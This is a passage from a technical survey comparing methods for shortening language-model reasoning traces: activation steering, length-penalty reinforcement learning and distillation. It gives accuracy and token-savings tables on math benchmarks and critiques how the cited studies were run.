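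FlowSteer adapts its change to each hidden state, but like SEAL, it steers at every blank line. It also uses SEAL's labels, which count every reflection as verbose, so training groups a check that catches a mistake with one that repeats a sum. The method therefore cannot learn from these labels which checks are useful, and better accuracy on hard problems would have to come from damaging the reasoning less.

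The FlowSteer paper compares its method with a tuned SEAL, a logit penalty, the Chain of Draft prompt, s1's budget forcing, and AlphaOne, which intervenes on tokens. The table shows accuracy and mean tokens on the two contests, from a single greedy run.

| Model and test | Unmodified | Chain of Draft | SEAL | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B, AIME 2024 | 6.7%, 13,807 | 20.0%, 12,419 | 33.3%, 10,517 | 33.3%, 10,211 |
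| Distilled 7B, AIME 2024 | 50.0%, 9,903 | 40.0%, 10,595 | 46.7%, 9,934 | 53.3%, 8,453 |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2024 | 63.3%, 10,791 | 70.0%, 9,498 | 60.0%, 10,795 | 76.7%, 9,848 |
| Distilled 7B, AMC 2023 | 72.5%, 5,431 | 80.0%, 4,360 | 90.0%, 3,627 | 90.0%, 3,177 |
| QwQ-32B, AMC 2023 | 80.0%, 6,053 | 85.0%, 5,169 | 82.5%, 5,452 | 90.0%, 5,698 |

On the 7B model, FlowSteer used 12% to 15% fewer tokens than SEAL with equal or higher accuracy. On QwQ-32B, FlowSteer got four more questions right out of 70 than the prompt did, but the prompt used fewer tokens on both tests. The 1.5B model's large gain on AIME came mostly from finishing more answers within the 15,000-token limit, since the unmodified model averaged 13,807 tokens.

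The paper's headline gain of 6 points over the best competing method comes from the 1.5B model on AMC 2023, where FlowSteer scored 72.5% and SEAL 66.5%. A single run on 40 problems can't produce a score of 66.5%. The nearest possible scores are 65.0% and 67.5%, which would put FlowSteer two or three questions ahead.

The extra network also takes time. Over all five tests, FlowSteer cut QwQ-32B's tokens by 10% but its time per answer by only 3%.

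### ReBalance: steering in both directions

*Efficient Reasoning with Balanced Thinking* (Li, Tu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ReBalance, which uses the model's confidence to set both the strength and the direction of steering. ReBalance measures the confidence c of a reasoning step with the same geometric mean that DEER uses for trial answers. It also tracks how much c varies between the latest steps.

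Using 500 MATH problems, they collected steps with low, fluctuating confidence, which they treat as overthinking, and steps with high, steady confidence, which they treat as underthinking (committing too early). The vector v points from the average underthinking state to the average overthinking state. At the first token of each step, ReBalance adds αv, where

α = B tanh(c − τ)

and τ is a high-confidence threshold. The amplitude B depends on the model and on how clearly the step falls into either group. With τ = 0.95 and B = 2, for example, a step with a confidence of 0.75 gives α = −0.39, which pushes the model to commit. A confidence of 0.99 gives α = +0.08, a slight push to explore. Confidence cannot exceed 1, so at a given B the push to explore always stays small.

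AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023 have 100 problems in total, and the reported scores are consistent with one answer per problem. The scores therefore convert to a total number of correct answers, shown here with the tokens saved.

| Model | Unmodified | Chain of Draft | NoWait | DEER | SEAL | ReBalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distilled 1.5B | 38 | 39, 12% | 38, 44% | 36, 34% | 45, 28% | 47, 20% |
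| Distilled 7B | 57 | 59, 17% | 57, 42% | 59, 24% | 52, 17% | 65, 16% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75 | 74, 13% | 73, 16% | 75, 13% | 70, 13% | 79, 18% |
| QwQ-32B | 71 | 70, 12% | 76, 35% | 73, 22% | 74, 17% | 78, 17% |

(The savings for the 7B model are uncertain, because the paper lists the same unmodified length, 11,923 tokens, for both AIME years.)

ReBalance got more answers right than the unmodified model and the other methods on all four models. Any one of its gains over the unmodified model could be chance, but four in the same direction are less likely to be. However, on three of the four models, the word ban NoWait saved at least twice as many tokens as ReBalance and still got at least as many answers right as the unmodified model. On QwQ-32B, NoWait was only two answers behind ReBalance.

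ReBalance's lead in accuracy is smaller on OlympiadBench, another set of hard problems. ReBalance raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy by 5.7 points and saved 2.6% of tokens, while DEER raised it by 5.5 points and saved 8.1%. On QwQ-32B, ReBalance gained 1.9 points and saved 9.7% of tokens, while Chain of Draft gained 1.0 point and saved 14.5%.

Two ablations support the two-way design. When Li and colleagues used a fixed negative strength, they saved tokens on MATH-500 but lost accuracy. When they set the amplitude for underthinking to zero on the 1.5B model, accuracy fell by 4.5 points on OlympiadBench and by at most 1 point on GSM8K and MATH-500, with little change in length. This is consistent with the push to explore helping on hard problems.

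Confidence is a less certain guide to which checks are wasted. ReBalance suppresses exploration when the model has low confidence in its last step, although low confidence may be justified on a hard step. DEER and CGRS do nearly the opposite, cutting reasoning short when the model has high confidence in a trial answer. These are different kinds of confidence, so both rules might work. But their success could also come from shortening traces moderately, with the timing mattering little. Applying the same total amount of steering at random times would separate these explanations, and this control exposed the weakness of Vitenko's gate. Li and colleagues' main comparison uses fixed steering strengths instead.

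The confidence score also comes from token probabilities, so the adaptive part of ReBalance is black-box in the looser sense used here. Only the vector requires access to activations. CGRS, which combines a confidence signal with a word ban, is missing from Li and colleagues' main comparison on mathematics, so the benefit of the vector itself has not been measured.

ReBalance's accuracy gains contrast with Vitenko's results, in which every method lost accuracy on mostly the same contests. The studies differ in sampling, since Vitenko drew eight answers per problem and Li and colleagues apparently drew one. Qwen3 is the only model family in both, and the model sizes differ. SEAL lost accuracy on Qwen3 in both studies. In Li and colleagues' tests, it lost 5 answers out of 100 on the 14B model, which makes ReBalance's gain of 4 on the same model more interesting. Testing ReBalance on Vitenko's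 128 problems, with eight samples per problem, would show whether the gain is real.

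## Length penalties and a stopping direction trained into the weights

A developer who can retrain a model can also use reinforcement learning with a reward that favors short traces. Such length penalties have produced some of the largest reductions in trace length of any black-box method, yet most tests of steering don't include them. Jayabahu and Adeleke, who trained a stopping direction into a model's weights, also tested length penalties, but only weak ones.

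### Rewarding short correct answers

In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each problem, called rollouts. A program grades them, and training then makes the better rollouts more likely and the worse ones less likely. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, give each rollout the reward

r = c × (1 − α σ((L − m) / s))

Here c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, L is the rollout's length, and m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct rollouts for the same problem. σ maps any number to one between 0 and 1, and α sets the strength of the penalty. A rollout's advantage is its reward minus the average reward of the other rollouts, and it determines how strongly training pushes the model toward or away from that rollout.

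For example, in a group of four rollouts with α = 0.2, the correct ones might have a mean length of 2,000 tokens and a standard deviation of 816.

| Length | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Correct | 0.95 | +0.37 |
| 2,000 | Correct | 0.90 | +0.30 |
| 3,000 | Correct | 0.85 | +0.23 |
| 1,500 | Wrong | 0 | −0.90 |

The shortest correct answer is reinforced most strongly, but even the longest correct answer scores far higher than the wrong one. m and s come from rollouts for the same problem, so the model does not lose reward merely because a hard problem needs a long trace.

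GRPO, a widely used algorithm, also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *LEAD* that this division can cancel α. Suppose the group contains only the three correct rollouts. Their rewards average 0.90, and after the division their advantages are +1.22, 0 and −1.22. With α = 0.02, the rewards would be ten times closer together, but the division would produce the same three advantages. A penalty meant to be mild therefore acts as strongly as a large one on every problem the model always solves. Arora and Zanette tried the division, saw length and accuracy both drop quickly, and left it out.

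Penalizing the length of wrong answers is riskier. If every rollout in a group is wrong, only length distinguishes them, so training favors the shortest wrong answer. Lee and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B for 1,200 steps with a bonus of up to 0.3 for short correct answers and a penalty of at most 0.01 for long wrong ones. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 65.8%, and the average output shrank from 5,553 tokens to 901. Without the penalty on wrong answers, one of two runs ended at 84.4% and 2,255 tokens, while the other fell to 59.6% and 591 tokens. Their remedy, ACOER, compares output length with a running average for the model's own correct traces and reduces the pressure to be short when accuracy drops. It shortened outputs on MATH-500 by 62% with accuracy close to the original model's.

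### What length penalties save

Arora and Zanette trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on 3,200 problems for 100 steps, which took about 20 hours on eight GH200 processors. With α = 0.1, traces on MATH-500 became 30% shorter and accuracy fell by 1 point. They also report that traces became about 50% shorter on GSM8K and 16% shorter on AIME 2024, with no real loss of accuracy. Traces on MATH-500 and AIME also became shorter with α = 0, which removes the penalty, so some of the shortening has another cause. Arora and Zanette suspect that the distilled models had room to improve because they had not gone through reinforcement learning.

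In *L1*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) train a model to follow a length given in the prompt, such as "Think for 1024 tokens." A correct answer receives a reward of 1, and every answer loses 0.0003 for each token by which it misses the target, so a correct answer that misses by 500 tokens receives 0.85. A second version, L1-Max, treats the number as a maximum. They trained a 1.5B model for 820 steps on a set of 40,000 problems. Its average length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics tests and within 20% to 40% on other subjects. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 points higher than budget forcing, which cuts the trace off.

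The penalty in Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, is cruder still: an answer longer than 4,000 tokens earns nothing. Earlier attempts with this rule had lost accuracy, and Liu and colleagues blame the training algorithm instead of the rule. They made three changes:

1. They divide advantages by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group.
2. They loosen a limit on how much one update can raise a token's probability. The limit had mostly affected rare words that open a new line of thought, such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".
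3. They discard problems on which all 16 rollouts earn the same reward. At the start of training, nearly half of all problems earned zero on every rollout, mainly because every rollout was too long.

On the distilled 7B model, DLER shortened responses by 59% on MATH and 76% on AIME 2024, and accuracy rose slightly on all five mathematics tests. These results are steadier than most because Liu and colleagues drew 16 answers per question, with a limit of 32,000 tokens. The average time per AIME answer fell from 93 seconds to 24. Words such as "Wait", "But" and "Alternatively" fell from 207 per response to 51, so the penalty suppressed most visible reflection without using any information about where in the network reflection occurs.

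This took 450 steps, each with 16 rollouts for 512 problems, or about 3.7 million rollouts. Arora and Zanette used 25,600. Liu and colleagues do not give processor hours, but stopping every rollout at 4,000 tokens reduces the compute each one needs.

Their results were worse on a stronger starting model, Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, where DLER saved 54% but accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.4% to 63.5%. They recovered the loss by keeping only the largest quarter of the weight changes, scaled to 70% of their size, and still saved 46%. The initial drop suggests that some of the distilled model's accuracy gain came from extra training on mathematics, which made up for any harm from shortening.

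Two methods from 2026 change where the pressure falls. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduce SWAP, which divides a trace into steps and checks how much each step raises the probability of the correct answer. A correct trace longer than the median correct one gets a penalty

P = λ × (L − median) / median

and SWAP charges most of P to the steps that helped least. If a trace of 3,000 tokens has a median of 2,000 to meet and λ is 0.2, P is 0.1. Suppose it has three steps, and only the first raised the log-probability of the answer, by 1. At a temperature of 1, the weights are proportional to e⁻¹, 1 and 1, so the useful step pays 0.016 and each of the others 0.042. SWAP thus attempts during training what Vitenko's gate attempted during generation, and it uses only token probabilities to do so.

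*Batched Contextual Reinforcement* (BCR; Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) shortens reasoning without a length term in the reward. During training, the model gets three problems at once and 5,120 tokens to solve them all. Only correct answers earn reward, so a long trace for the first problem can leave too little room for the third. The model's reasoning stays short when it is later given one problem at a time.

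| Method | Model and tests | Training problems | Tokens saved | Accuracy change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | Distilled 7B, MATH-500 | 3,200 | 30% | −1 |
| L1-Max | Distilled 7B, five tests | 40,000 for the 1.5B version | 61% | −5.2 |
| DLER | Distilled 7B, five tests | 40,000 | 69% | +1.7 |
| SWAP | Distilled 7B, five tests | 40,000 | 51% | +2.6 |
| BCR | Qwen3-4B-Thinking, five tests | 9,000 | 22% | +4.1 |

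The L1-Max figures come from SWAP's developers. DLER's five tests differ from those used for SWAP and BCR, so the rows can't be used to rank the methods. BCR's accuracy gain depends heavily on AIME 2025, where it solved four more problems out of 30. On a 1.5B model, BCR saved 40% to 63%, but accuracy fell by 3.8 points on MATH-500 and 6.7 on AIME 2025. The BCR abstract nevertheless describes accuracy as maintained or improved.

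### A direction for having settled on an answer

Jayabahu and Adeleke also worked with the distilled 7B model. They wanted it to stop reasoning once it could answer correctly, which happens at a different point in each trace.

They collected 664 traces on 83 problems and kept the correct ones. In each, they stopped the model after successive chunks of reasoning, prompted it to answer, and recorded the probability it gave to the first token of the right answer. They defined the lock-in point as the first chunk where this probability reaches 0.9 and never drops below it again. The halt vector is the average activation after that point minus the average before it, over the 457 traces that have reasoning both before and after it.

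Both averages come from the same traces, so differences in problem difficulty cannot produce this direction, whereas they could produce ThinkEdit's, which contrasts long traces with short ones. Position in the trace could still produce it, because the vector separates late tokens from early ones. Jayabahu and Adeleke acknowledge that pushing a model toward the late end would naturally make it finish. They rejected another version, which contrasted correct with incorrect traces. It separated the two groups almost perfectly at the network's first layer, before the model had computed anything, so it probably reflected the wording of the problem.

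The halt vector works badly as an ordinary steering vector. Jayabahu and Adeleke added it at layer 18 of 28, scaled to 10% of the average activation's magnitude. The median trace shrank by 31%, from 4,746 tokens to 3,256, and accuracy fell from 72% to about 56%. When the vector was scaled to 25%, the median trace was 18 tokens long and accuracy was 12%. At this layer, the vector controls when the model stops, whether or not it has reached an answer. Adding the same vector at layer 24 left accuracy at 72% but barely shortened the traces.

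To time the push, they trained the model to make it itself, and only once it could answer the problem. For each training problem, they found the earliest point in the trace at which the model would answer correctly if forced to stop and answer. Finding this point requires the answer key, so it is possible only during training.

### Why training the projection made traces longer

The training changes the attention parts of layers 0 to 18 with LoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to existing weights. Layers 19 to 27 stay frozen, so they go on reading the halt vector as they did before. For each token after the forced-answer point, the target for layer 18 is

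h* = h + (α/100) n u

where h is the unmodified model's activation, n the average length of such activations, u the halt vector scaled to length one, and α = 25. Training penalizes the squared distance between the actual activation and this target. It also includes the usual language-model loss on the full trace.

A simpler objective would reward only a large component along u. Suppose that u = (1, 0), the ordinary state is (2, 3), and steering would add 2, so the target is (4, 3). The states (4, 3), (4, 9) and (4, −5) all have the required component of 4, so the simpler objective scores them equally, although their squared distances from the full target are 0, 36 and 64. The frozen layers also use the second number, which the simpler objective leaves unconstrained.

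The simpler objective failed even on the problems used for training. The run with the largest component along u made traces 43% longer and lowered accuracy from 81.2% to 57.3%, and the thinking did not end in 39% of traces. Jayabahu and Adeleke measured how far each trained model's activations had moved sideways, meaning in directions other than u. Activations moved at least 5.2 units sideways for each unit along u in models trained on the component alone, and at most 3.7 in models trained on the whole activation. Models with more sideways movement also tended to be less accurate.

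The evidence that sideways movement is the cause is incomplete. Even in the worst model, the activations mostly stayed within the range that the unmodified model covers. Jayabahu and Adeleke also tried to repair the simpler objective by penalizing sideways movement. They treat that test as uninformative because the activations then hardly moved along u either.

### Results from 24 training problems

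Jayabahu and Adeleke trained on the whole activation with 24 problems, chosen because the model kept reasoning at length after it could already answer them. They then tested the model on five sets of other problems with a limit of 16,000 tokens. The first set has 100 problems chosen in the same way as the training problems.

| Test | Accuracy before and after | Thinking tokens before and after | Saved |
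|---|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | 84.5%, 83.5% | 6,617, 5,014 | 24% |
| AMC | 81.3%, 82.2% | 6,280, 4,760 | 24% |
| AIME 2024 | 51.2%, 49.2% | 10,413, 7,898 | 24% |
| AIME 2025 | 35.8%, 38.5% | 10,808, 8,376 | 22% |
| MATH-500 | 93.4%, 93.0% | 3,101, 2,495 | 20% |

The token limit makes the trained model's AIME accuracies look somewhat better than they should. The unmodified model did not finish its reasoning in 31% of the AIME 2024 traces and 38% of the AIME 2025 traces, and training cut these shares to 6% and 9%. Finishing more often helps users who have such a limit, but it can hide correct answers lost to shortening. The trained model would have less of this advantage under a looser limit.

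To test whether the direction matters, Jayabahu and Adeleke repeated the training with two other directions of the same strength. Their guessing-game direction shortened traces on AMC by 2%, and a random direction lengthened them by 3%. They tested only one random direction, but the gap from the halt vector's 24% reduction is large, and two more training runs with that vector gave nearly the same reduction. The reduction therefore depends on the particular direction and not just on training the model to change something at the right moment.

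Across the 100 similar problems, the removable share of a trace had a correlation of 0.70 with the share that training removed (95% interval 0.25 to 0.85). If a trace has 6,000 tokens and the model could have answered after 2,000, two thirds of it is removable. Both shares depend on the length of the original trace, which alone could produce some correlation. This effect seems small, because a simulated method that cuts every trace by the same share had a correlation of 0.11.

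Length penalties, like the halt vector, shorten reasoning by different amounts on different problems. Arora and Zanette's model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K than one trained with α = 0, but only 22% fewer on AIME 2024. Jayabahu and Adeleke argue that this adaptation distinguishes the halt vector from a length penalty, but the simulated method is not a length penalty. Nobody has measured the correlation for a model trained with a penalty.

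Training on 150 problems in a single run, instead of 24, reduced the saving on similar problems to 0.2%, because the language-model loss, which teaches the model to reproduce full-length traces, outweighed the other loss term. Averaging the weights of up to six models, each trained on 24 problems, kept the saving at about 25%. A stronger push saved 31% on the training problems but lowered accuracy by 7 points.

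### A weak penalty as the baseline

Jayabahu and Adeleke's own length penalty saved 5.9% on AMC and lowered accuracy by 1.0 point. Their best attempt at a separate token budget for each problem saved 4.5%. The halt vector saved 24%, which looks like a clear advantage for methods that use knowledge of the model's internals.

Other groups have done far better with penalties on the same model. DLER saved 66% on AMC and raised accuracy by 1.5 points. Jayabahu and Adeleke cite Arora and Zanette's method as saving 36% on MATH with a loss of 2.2 points, and state that they do not beat a well-tuned length penalty. Their weak result with penalties is better evidence about those particular runs than about penalties in general.

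The same goes for their conclusion that rewarding whole traces can only trim the longest ones because a model cannot learn where to stop from a single number. DLER shortened correct responses on AIME 2024 from 245 reasoning steps to 108. Those responses were not stuck in endless loops, so a well-trained penalty must also shorten ordinary successful reasoning.

No published test of SEAL, CREST, ASC or VERS compares steering with a strong length penalty on the same questions under the same settings, and the halt vector's in-house baseline does not provide that comparison either. The next best evidence comes from separate papers that used the same model and similar tests. The table shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy in percentage points.

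| Model and test | Methods that use internals | Training for brevity |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled 7B, MATH | ASC: 61%, +0.2; CREST: 34%, +0.8; halt vector: 20%, −0.4 | DLER: 59%, +0.6; SWAP: 58%, +0.6 |
| Distilled 7B, AIME | CREST: 31%, 0.0; halt vector: 24%, −2.0 | DLER: 76%, +0.2; SWAP: 46%, +4.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH-500 | VERS: 31%, −3.1 | ACOER: 62%, about the same |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking, MATH-500 | Steer2Edit: about 35%, −4.7 | BCR: 28%, +0.4 |

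Token limits, sampling and baselines differ within every row, so gaps of a few points mean little. On ordinary MATH problems, the ASC paper's result matches those of the best length penalties, though nobody has rerun ASC on this model. On the AIME contests, the penalties do much better. In the two Qwen3 rows, training for brevity lost less accuracy. I would not trust the exact margins, but they fairly consistently favor training for brevity.

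### Early exit under two kinds of decoding

Jayabahu and Adeleke also compared the halt vector with DEER, which ends the reasoning once a trial answer looks confident. In their main table, DEER lost 6.7 points on AIME 2024 and the halt vector lost 2.0, for nearly the same saving. But they sampled at least four answers per question for the halt vector and ran DEER only once, with greedy decoding, and they measured each method against its own baseline. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so DEER's 6.7-point loss in a single run is a difference of two questions.

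Their appendix allows a fairer comparison because it includes greedy runs of the model with the halt vector trained in. It also includes DEER at a stricter confidence threshold, 0.98 instead of 0.95. Both methods use greedy decoding, and the baseline is the unmodified model's greedy run.

| Test | Halt vector | DEER, threshold 0.98 |
|---|---|---|
| Similar problems | 13%, +1.0 | 55%, +5.0 |
| AMC | 2% longer, −8.4 | 38%, −2.4 |
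| AIME 2024 | 18%, −6.7 | 24%, −3.4 |
| MATH-500 | 20%, +1.0 | 45%, +0.2 |

DEER shortens reasoning more on every test and is not clearly less accurate on any of them. However, greedy decoding makes this model loop, and DEER is good at breaking loops, so the table probably overstates DEER's lead in normal use. Neither comparison shows how the two methods would rank with sampling.

The halt vector looks better as an addition to DEER. With the 0.95 threshold, DEER used 13% to 25% fewer thinking tokens on the trained model than on the unmodified one, and accuracy differed by about 1 point at most. The trained model seems to reach a confident answer sooner, a saving that early exit alone cannot provide.

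### Data, training cost and adjustability

The best argument for using the model's internals is that it takes little data. The halt vector needed 83 problems to find the direction and 24 to train it into the weights, while the smallest length-penalty study used 3,200 and several others used 40,000. Ordinary fine-tuning on shortened traces of the same 24 problems made the reasoning 15% longer and lowered accuracy by 10 points, so the small data set alone does not explain the halt vector's success. Nobody has tried a length penalty on so few problems, which would be the natural control.

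This advantage matters little in mathematics, because graded problems are plentiful. It could matter more in a field where checking answers requires an expert. However, the halt vector has been tested only on mathematics and on one model, and it also needs correct answers for its training problems.

For a small user, steering has a large advantage over training because it needs much less compute. Computing SEAL's vector takes one pass over 1,000 problems, while Arora and Zanette's training took about 160 processor hours. For a company that serves millions of answers a day, 160 hours is a minor expense that a further 10% saving would soon repay. The larger risk in training is a failed run, whereas users can switch off a steering vector that works badly. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, one of two training runs with the same reward collapsed.

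An operator can also change the strength of steering for each request, whereas Arora and Zanette's penalty requires a separate training run for every value of α. L1 removes much of this difference by letting the user set the length in the prompt, but it lost about 5 points of accuracy on the 7B model in the SWAP paper's tests. Training the halt vector into the weights lets the model run on standard software, but changing the strength then requires another short training run.

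## Distillation from steered and naturally short traces

Distillation is a simpler way to train for brevity than reinforcement learning. A developer collects short traces and fine-tunes the model to reproduce them. Steering can supply those traces. The developer steers the model offline, saves its output, and trains the unsteered model on that output. The trained model then needs no extra code. This is only worth doing if the model learns brevity better from steered traces than from other short traces.

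### Keeping the shortest correct trace

Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models*, describe the basic black-box recipe. The model writes several solutions to each training question, and a program keeps the shortest correct one. Supervised fine-tuning then minimizes

loss = −Σ log p(token | question, earlier tokens)

over the tokens of each kept trace, which makes that trace more likely. If a model solves a question correctly in 1,800, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens and incorrectly in 1,200, the recipe keeps the trace of 1,800. It selects within each question because the shortest traces in the whole pool would come mostly from easy questions.

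In *Concise-9B*, Lorup (2026) applied a version of this recipe to Qwen3.5-9B. In each of two rounds, the current model wrote four samples for each of 3,000 training problems, with a limit of 8,000 thinking tokens, and Lorup kept the two shortest correct ones. About 9% of the training examples came from a separate step in which the model read its four samples and derived the answer again. On 8,983 held-out questions, the trained model used 34% fewer tokens and scored 82.0%, compared with 82.2% before training. The interval for the change is −0.77 to +0.36 points, which meets the strict standard of equivalence within one point.

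To see which reasoning training had removed, Lorup made both models give a trial answer every 2,048 thinking tokens and found the point after which the answer no longer changed. On 3,551 of the questions, 86% of the removed reasoning came after that point. Training had mostly removed redundant reasoning, without using any signal from inside the model. A simple rule, stopping the unmodified model's reasoning once three trial answers in a row agreed, did much worse. It lowered accuracy by 2.4 points on one set of questions and 9.2 on a harder one.

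The trained model did worse than the original on the hardest problems, but this showed only when the token limit was raised. With a limit of 32,000 thinking tokens, the trained model solved 3 more of 279 competition problems than the original. When Lorup let unfinished traces continue to 80,000 tokens, the trained model solved 15 fewer than the original.

The savings also depend on the model. The recipe saved 43% on Qwen3.5-4B, the model Lorup developed it on, but only 1% to 4% on Olmo-3-7B-Think. Olmo's traces were already much shorter, and the method can only choose among correct traces that a model already writes.

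### Traces shortened by other means

Other methods edit traces or get them from another model. TokenSkip trains a model to leave out tokens that contribute little to the reasoning. C3oT uses GPT-4o to remove redundant text from traces. CoT-Valve trains an add-on to QwQ-32B's weights, controls trace length by changing the add-on's strength, and then trains other models on the resulting traces. *Better Starts, Better Ends* (2026) criticizes training on fixed traces like these because they may differ from what the student writes on its own.

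Du, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *S3-CoT*, use steering to get short traces in the student's own style. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the method works as follows:

1. Give the model grade-school problems from GSM8K with a prompt for either long or short reasoning. At each layer, take the average difference between its states at the last token of the two prompts. This is the length direction.
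2. Steer 15 consecutive layers toward short reasoning at three strengths, which gives traces of different lengths.
3. Keep the traces with correct answers. If no answer key is available, keep only those questions on which all the versions agree. This second filter kept 5,655 of 6,838 samples, and 99.88% of those were correct.
4. Fine-tune on the traces, starting with those at least 90% as long as the original and gradually adding shorter ones. A second prompt goes with the original traces, so the model also keeps its full-length mode.

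Stronger steering made the model repeat itself, so Du and colleagues tried the settings on 100 questions first. They also found that training only on the shortest traces saved more tokens but substantially lowered accuracy.

They compared the result with models trained on other data and with published models trained under length penalties, including Arora and Zanette's model and LASER-DE. The table shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy in points, averaged over GSM8K, MATH, AMC 2023 and AIME 2024. Qwen2.5-7B is an ordinary chat model.

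| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Concise prompt, no training | 36%, −1.4 | 20%, −5.5 |
| TokenSkip | 12%, −1.1 | – |
| C3oT | 8%, +1.2 | 5%, −1.1 |
| CoT-Valve | 7% longer, −2.9 | 70%, −18.1 |
| S3-CoT | 22%, +1.2 | 16%, −0.6 |
| Arora and Zanette | – | 27%, −0.7 |
| LASER-DE | – | 56%, −1.0 |

S3-CoT had the best balance among the methods that train on collected traces. But its accuracy gain on Qwen2.5-7B comes entirely from the two contests, which together have 70 problems. CoT-Valve was a weak baseline for that model because its traces came from QwQ-32B, which writes more than Qwen2.5-7B.

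On the distilled 7B model, both length penalties shortened reasoning more than S3-CoT did, with nearly the same accuracy. Du and colleagues suspect that the penalized models had trained on problems similar to the test questions, so they also ran medical tests. There, LASER-DE shortened reasoning by 35% and S3-CoT by 20%, and both stayed within about half a point of the unmodified model's accuracy. Similar training problems may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it. S3-CoT needed only two A100 processors, while the length penalties typically need eight H100s.

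The comparison leaves out two simple sources of data: the model's own shortest unsteered traces and the traces it writes when asked to be brief. The latter would be a natural control because the length direction also comes from prompts for brevity.

### Students trained on steered and natural traces

Vitenko compared training on naturally short traces with training on steered ones. Qwen3-8B generated four ordinary traces and four traces steered with the VERS direction for each of 6,588 MATH training questions. Of these questions, 6,268 had a usable trace of each kind. Vitenko trained one student on the shortest correct ordinary trace for each of the 6,268 questions and another on the shortest correct steered trace. Both students then ran without steering.

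Two more students learned by direct preference optimization, or DPO, which trains on pairs of traces. It increases the probability of the preferred trace relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair is

−log σ(β(Δ₊ − Δ₋))

where Δ₊ and Δ₋ are the changes in the log-probability of the preferred and rejected traces since training began, and σ is the same function as in Arora and Zanette's reward. Vitenko set β to 0.1. Before training, both changes are zero and the loss is 0.69. If the preferred trace gains 4 and the rejected one loses 6, the difference is 10 and the loss falls to 0.31.

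In most pairs, the chosen trace was the question's shortest correct natural trace for one student and its shortest correct steered trace for the other. The rejected trace was the question's longest correct natural trace for both students, and it had to be at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. The table shows tokens saved and the change in accuracy on 1,000 mixed MATH questions and 400 hard ones.

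| Training | Mixed questions | Hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on natural traces | 0.2%, −0.52 | 2.1%, −0.88 |
| Fine-tuning on steered traces | 33.2%, −0.85 | 28.7%, −1.44 |
| DPO with natural traces | 8.5%, −0.12 | 7.7%, −0.25 |
| DPO with steered traces | 9.7%, −0.40 | 9.7%, −0.50 |

In ordinary fine-tuning, the steered traces accounted for nearly all of the difference. The student trained on them met the 2-point non-inferiority limit on the mixed questions, but not on the hard ones. Its accuracy fell 0.85 points from the original model's 97.7%, which means 37% more wrong answers.

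Steering may not be the main cause of that loss. The student trained on naturally short traces lost about 60% as much accuracy on each test as the student trained on steered traces, though its reasoning did not become much shorter. The difference in accuracy between the two students could be due to chance. When Vitenko steered the 8B model directly, the model lost only 0.02 points on the mixed questions and 0.31 on the hard ones. Fine-tuning or the selection of short traces therefore probably caused some of the loss.

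The student also wrote shorter traces outside its training data. On GSM8K, its traces were 44.7% shorter and its accuracy fell by 0.36 points. On AIME and AMC problems, its traces were 15.7% shorter and its accuracy fell by 4.46 points, so distillation did not remove the accuracy loss seen with steering on competition problems.

### Why steered traces helped in only one recipe

The natural traces averaged about 4,070 tokens, barely shorter than the unmodified model's average of 4,578 on the mixed test. The steered traces averaged about 2,670 tokens, 34% less than the natural ones. Each student's outputs were roughly as long as the traces it was trained on, and the student trained on steered traces wrote 33% less than the other.

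Choosing the best of four samples also gives a weak training signal. It can make a given correct trace at most four times as likely, a tiny change when spread over thousands of tokens. Steering has no such limit and can produce traces that the unmodified model would almost never write, with nearly all the doubting paragraphs missing. After training on these traces, the student wrote 1.7 doubting paragraphs per trace, down from 21.5.

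DPO gets more information from natural traces because it also trains the model on what to avoid. Both DPO students rejected the same kind of long natural trace, which may be why the source of the preferred trace mattered so little. The loss also depends on the probability of a whole trace, so small changes in probability at thousands of tokens can make it low before the model's traces become much shorter. Vitenko didn't test these explanations.

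The two recipes also used different amounts of data, with 2,477 pairs for DPO and 6,268 traces for fine-tuning. Vitenko chose the learning rates by the loss after 20 steps on natural data, not by how much each rate shortened reasoning. The results therefore allow a fairly good comparison of the data sources within each recipe, but they do not show how much DPO could shorten reasoning after more tuning.

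DPO on Qwen3-1.7B worked better with naturally short traces than with steered ones. The table compares VERS applied directly with students in which Vitenko trained all the weights.

| Method | MATH-500 | 400 other MATH questions |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on natural traces | 0.3%, −0.4 | 1.4% longer, −1.6 |
| Fine-tuning on steered traces | 29.2%, −2.8 | 25.5%, −2.8 |
| DPO with natural traces | 25.3%, −1.0 | 23.0%, +0.1 |
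| DPO with steered traces | 18.1%, −0.1 | 14.9%, +0.9 |
| VERS during generation | 31.3%, −3.1 | 32.2%, −3.1 |

DPO with natural traces is black-box and non-inferior on both tests. It saved 6 to 9 percentage points less than VERS but lost 2 to 3 points less accuracy. A version trained with LoRA saved about as much but just missed the non-inferiority limit on both tests. Each student was trained only once, so a repeat could change the ranking of the closer results.

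Vitenko also tried to repair the fine-tuned 1.7B student by training it on unsteered traces wherever steering had lost the correct answer. On another set of MATH questions, this student used 32.5% fewer tokens and lost 1.5 points of accuracy (the interval reached −2.4). That was the smallest loss among the fine-tuned students that wrote much shorter traces, but the result still did not establish non-inferiority.

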